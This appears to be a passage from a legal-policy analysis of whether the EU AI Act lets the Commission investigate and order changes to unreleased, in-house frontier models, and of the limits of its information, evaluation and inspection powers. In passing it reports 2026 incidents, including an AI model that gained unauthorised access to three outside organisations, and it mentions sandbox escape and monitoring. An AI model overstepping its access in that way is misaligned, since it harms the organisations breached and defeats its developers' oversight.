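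| **Narrow reading** | Outside, unless shared run | Outside until the first EU recipient | Covered if shared run | Outside, unless shared run | Outside |
| **Broad reading** | Also covered if EU staff use | Also covered if EU staff use | Also covered if EU staff use | Covered if EU staff use and the scientific exemption fails | Covered on the Commission's example, not on Recital 97 |
| **Deciding fact** | Which pre-training run it came from | Whether anyone in the EU had access | Whether it shares a run with GPT-6 Astra | What else OpenAI uses it for | Whether the Commission's example is good law |

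## What the Commission can do about an unreleased model

The Commission has been able to enforce Chapter V since 2 August 2026. It can demand information about a general-purpose model, evaluate the model, order changes and impose fines. But it holds these powers over a model's "provider", and under Article 3(3) a company becomes a provider only by placing the model on the market. The Commission may therefore have to prove that the Act covers an unreleased model before it can require the developer to provide information about it.

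### Five powers

| Power | What it allows | Difficulty if nobody has marketed the model |
|---|---|---|
| Article 90: alerts | A panel of independent scientists can warn the AI Office about a model that it suspects of posing a concrete risk at Union level | The panel can send the alert, but the AI Office then has only the powers below |
| Article 91: information | The Commission can request documents and other information | Only the model's provider has to answer |
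| Article 92: evaluation | The AI Office can evaluate the model or appoint experts to do so, with access through an API or to source code | Only the model's provider has to give access |
| Article 93: orders | The Commission can require compliance with Articles 53 and 54, measures against systemic risk, or the model's restriction, withdrawal or recall | Only providers have to obey, and some orders make sense only for a model on the market |
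| Article 101: fines | The Commission can fine a provider for breaking the rules or refusing a request | The developer may not be a provider |

Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the AI Office may evaluate a model to investigate its systemic risks even if nobody suspects a breach, in particular after an alert from the scientific panel. This purpose fits an unreleased model well, because a model can pose systemic risks without being on sale. However, the duty to give access still falls on the provider.

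Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law-firm blog WSGR Data Advisor (2026). For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million. A company that trains models but sells nothing has little or no turnover, so its maximum is €15 million, which is probably small compared with the cost of a frontier training run. Such a company is also the most likely to keep its models in-house.

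### The circle

Under Article 91, the Commission can question only a "provider", meaning a company that has already placed the model on the market. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 91*, from the non-profit's online edition of the Act, inserts this definition beside the word.

Suppose the AI Office hears that a Californian developer with no products in the EU has given its Dublin engineers an agent built on an unreleased frontier model. The AI Office wants to know who uses the agent and for what, because under the integration argument the developer is a provider if the engineers rely on the agent for their work, but probably not if they are only testing it. The Commission needs the answers to show that the developer is a provider, but the developer can reply that it isn't one and so doesn't have to answer.

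A court might not accept this reply. Under Article 91, the European Commission can request any additional information needed to assess "compliance of the provider with this Regulation", and the first step in that assessment is to find out which rules apply to the company. An authority could do very little if it had to prove its jurisdiction before asking questions about it. Still, the article is written for companies that are already providers, and applying it to a company that might be one stretches the wording.

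If the Commission fines a company for refusing to answer and the Court of Justice then decides that the company was never a provider, the fine will be annulled. But a company that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its turnover if its contested reading of the Act is wrong. Most large companies would probably answer while reserving the right to argue that they are not providers.

### Developers with other models on sale

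The circularity matters less for a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic, which already provides several models. Suppose a developer sells model A in the EU and keeps model B in-house. The Commission can ask which pre-training run B came from, because the duties for A cover B if the two share a run. It can ask whether B generated training data for A, because the computation used to generate that data counts towards A's total. It can also ask how the company isolates its test environments, because Article 55(1)(b) requires the provider to assess risks from A's development. The Commission can ask all these questions to check whether the company complies with the Act for A, even if the answers mostly concern B.

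This works less well for evaluations. Article 92 gives the Commission access to "the general-purpose AI model concerned". If B turns out to have its own pre-training run, the Commission loses its simplest reason for demanding access to B and would need one of the contested arguments for treating the developer as B's provider.

If a developer notifies the Commission under Article 52 before training a model it plans to sell, the AI Office at least knows about the model. The notification also makes it awkward for the developer to claim later that the Act didn't apply. But it doesn't prove that anyone placed the model on the market, and a cautious company may notify before it is sure it has to.

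The Commission can also designate a model as having systemic risk without notification from the developer, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel. But designation changes only the model's classification, not the developer's status, so the Commission could designate an unreleased model without anyone owing the duties that normally follow.

### Powers over in-house systems

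The Digital Omnibus gave the AI Office a way to investigate in-house tools that avoids the circularity. The Office's exclusive competence under the European Commission's *Article 75* covers AI systems, and the Californian developer became the provider of the Dublin agent when it put the agent into service, whether or not it also counts as the provider of the model.

Article 75 covers a system only if "the same provider" developed both the system and the model. This condition is there to identify systems whose maker also made the model, and the Dublin agent is one of them. The developer might object that an unmarketed model has no provider, so the condition isn't met, but that reading seems overly technical.

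The Office's powers over systems are in some ways stronger than those over models. According to the amending law, as reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the AI Office can:

- order a company to give access to its AI systems and explain them;
- order it to keep data and documents;
- enter its business premises in the Union, copy its records and question its staff;
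- impose periodic penalties of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover for each day that the company resists an inspection or ignores a binding decision.

Articles 91 to 93 include no power to enter premises. The Office has five years from the end of an infringement to fine the operator of a system, which helps if internal use is discovered late.

Very few of the duties that the Office could enforce apply to an in-house coding agent. The Office can inspect the agent thoroughly and fine the company for obstructing the inspection, but the most important duties fall on the model's provider, and the Office has weaker powers over models than over the agent.

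An inspection might be useful mainly for the facts it produces. It could show, for example, that 200 engineers in Dublin had used the agent daily since March, or that the underlying model came from the same training run as one on sale. The AI Office may use what it collects only "for the purpose of this Regulation", but Chapter V is part of the Regulation, so the Office could presumably use those facts to argue that the developer is the model's provider.

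This approach has limits. The Office has to tell the company the subject and purpose of an inspection, so it can't openly inspect a harmless coding tool to gather evidence about the model. It also can't enter an office in California. According to recital 33 in *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, the Office should not use a related general power to get around the conditions on one of its other powers. The recital is about the powers over systems, but a developer could argue by analogy that the Office shouldn't use an inspection to obtain what Article 91 doesn't let it request. That argument is weaker if the Office has a real reason to inspect the system, such as a suspicion that the company also uses it to rank job applicants.

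### Orders that assume a market

Even if the Commission establishes that an in-house model has a provider, it still has to find an order that would make the model safer.

Article 93 of the AI Act lists three kinds of measures that the European Commission can request. The last is to restrict the making available of a model, withdraw it or recall it. These are the toughest measures against a model on sale, but they do almost nothing to one that never left the company, because there are no customers to take it back from. At most, the Commission could stop the developer from releasing it later. Withdrawal takes a model off the market, but an unreleased model is already off the market, and the developer's staff could presumably go on using it.

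The Commission could try to read "recall" more broadly. The Act's definition of recalling an AI system includes taking it out of service or disabling its use. If the same definition applied to models, the Commission could order a developer to switch off an in-house model. But the definition covers systems "made available to deployers" and doesn't mention models. A court would probably want clearer wording before letting the Commission stop a company's internal research.

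An order to mitigate risk fits an in-house model much better, because it can require measures that don't depend on the developer having customers. For example, the Commission could require the developer to restrict an agent's internet access, store the model's parameters more securely, limit what the agent may do without human approval, or monitor it for attempts to escape.

However, the Commission can order mitigation only after an evaluation under Article 92 has led to a "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk at Union level. To carry out that evaluation, it needs access to the model. If the developer contests its status as a provider when the Commission seeks access, the order may come months after the risk arises.

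The Commission also cannot simply order the developer to comply with Article 55. The Act's compliance orders cover only Articles 53 and 54, on paperwork, copyright and representatives. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, a legal analysis, describes them more broadly, as orders to comply with the provider's obligations. For a breach of Article 55, the Commission can fine the developer, or evaluate the model and order mitigation. The same limit applies to released models, but the Commission can threaten to take those off the market.

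A negotiated solution may be more realistic. Before requesting access to a model, the AI Office can start a "structured dialogue" about the provider's internal testing and safeguards. If the provider offers during a dialogue under Article 93 to mitigate a systemic risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the matter. Lawfare compares this with EU competition law, where a company can end an investigation by promising to change its behaviour, without a formal finding. A developer could promise to keep an in-house model off the open internet without admitting that the Act covers it, and the Commission would get an enforceable safeguard without having to defend Recital 97 in court.

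### Enforcement in 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers began, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August, but that was a Saturday, so 24 August is more likely.

Mondaq describes two sets of requests from the Commission. One asked developers of some of the most advanced models about safety, security, external evaluations and monitoring after release. The other, about transparency and copyright, went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published summaries of their training data. The figure of 30 therefore isn't the number of companies asked about safety.

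The requests were titled "Simple request for information". Under the Omnibus rules for systems, a company may decline to answer a simple request but can be fined for a misleading answer. Article 91 has no separate category of simple request for models, and Mondaq calls the requests legally binding. The title still leaves some doubt about whether a recipient could have refused to answer.

At least one of the questions is relevant to models before release. Commission Vice-President Henna Virkkunen told the scientific panel on 9 October that the security questions covered whether models run in environments they can't break out of (Constantin, 2026, *'AI must remain under human direction'*). That question is mainly about testing, but the Commission can ask it of any company with models on the market.

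Constantin also relays a Euronews report that the AI Office sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's hacking incidents, after finding the documents they had provided voluntarily insufficient. In Anthropic's case, a model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies sell models in the EU, so neither could refuse to answer by claiming it isn't a provider. The requests therefore don't show whether a company that has never released a model could refuse on that ground.

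The Commission official who argued that an escaped model can fall under the Act also said the Commission won't apply the rules during the test phase, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*.

This significant concession makes it hard to see what the Act would achieve. If the duties begin when a model escapes, the developer has no earlier duty to evaluate the model or secure its environment, even though doing so could prevent the escape. The Commission could then demand an incident report and order mitigation, but it couldn't fairly fine the developer for earlier omissions. The official also left out the most common case, in which staff rely on a finished model every day and nothing goes wrong.

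The Commission still depends heavily on what companies choose to tell it. Officials said in July that OpenAI and Anthropic had informed them of the incidents before making them public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. A company that sells nothing in Europe would have less reason to inform the Commission.

Employees can also tell the Commission about unreleased models. The Commission has a whistleblower tool through which people in the technology industry can report possible violations confidentially, and the AI Office has added 38 staff, according to Financial Express' *Europe’s stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2*. A tip may be the only way for the Commission to learn that an unreleased model exists. An engineer would also know where colleagues use the model and which training run produced it. But an employee who reads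 the Act narrowly may conclude that there is no violation to report.

### Ways to settle the question

The Commission could revise its guidelines without waiting for new legislation. It could state whether a model with systemic risk can ever qualify for the exemption for internal use, what makes an internal process "essential", and when a staff trial no longer counts as a test. Finck, Wernick and Meding would presumably welcome it if the guidelines also covered the research exemption.

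Clearer guidelines would also make fines fairer, since a company could no longer say it had no way of knowing the Commission's view. But the guidelines can't go further than the Act, so they won't help if the Court of Justice reads the Act narrowly.

An amendment could settle the matter, most simply by treating a company as a provider when it puts a *model* into service, including for its own use. That would require changes to Article 2(1)(a) and to the definitions in Article 3(3) and 3(11). On its own, this change would be too broad, because it would extend the Article 53 paperwork to small models used only in-house. Legislators could limit it to models with systemic risk and to the duties in Article 55. They should also let the Commission order compliance with Article 55 under Article 93 and restrict a dangerous model's internal use.

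Under Article 112, the Commission must evaluate by August 2028 whether the AI Office has sufficient powers, and must review the whole Act by August 2029. Those reviews would be good opportunities to amend the Act, but they come late for a problem that arose in 2026. The legislators can act faster, as they did with the Omnibus in July 2026, though that law did not change the definition of a model's provider.

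There is a serious case for regulating models only on release. Many experiments fail, and a developer that had to assess every experiment might run fewer. Release also gives companies a clear date to plan around, whereas the start of internal use is often debatable. If an experiment injures someone or leads to a computer break-in, other laws already apply.

The risk of relocation is a more practical objection. If giving an agent to engineers in Dublin brought the underlying model under Article 55, a developer could withdraw the engineers' access. The model would be just as dangerous in California, but the AI Office would know less about it, and Ireland might lose the jobs.

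Legislators could avoid this by attaching the duty to the company instead of the place of use. Any company that sells a model with systemic risk in the EU would then have to assess its in-house frontier models too, wherever it runs them. California's Senate Bill 53 also attaches its duties on internal use to the developer. An EU rule of this kind would draw complaints that the EU was regulating research in other countries, and it would not cover companies that sell nothing in the EU.

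These objections are convincing for early experiments and small models, but much less so for a finished frontier model whose developer lets it act on live systems. Other laws mostly deal with harm after it happens and don't require anyone to test the model first. An amendment could exempt training and contained experiments, and apply Article 55 from the day staff begin to rely on such a model for their work.
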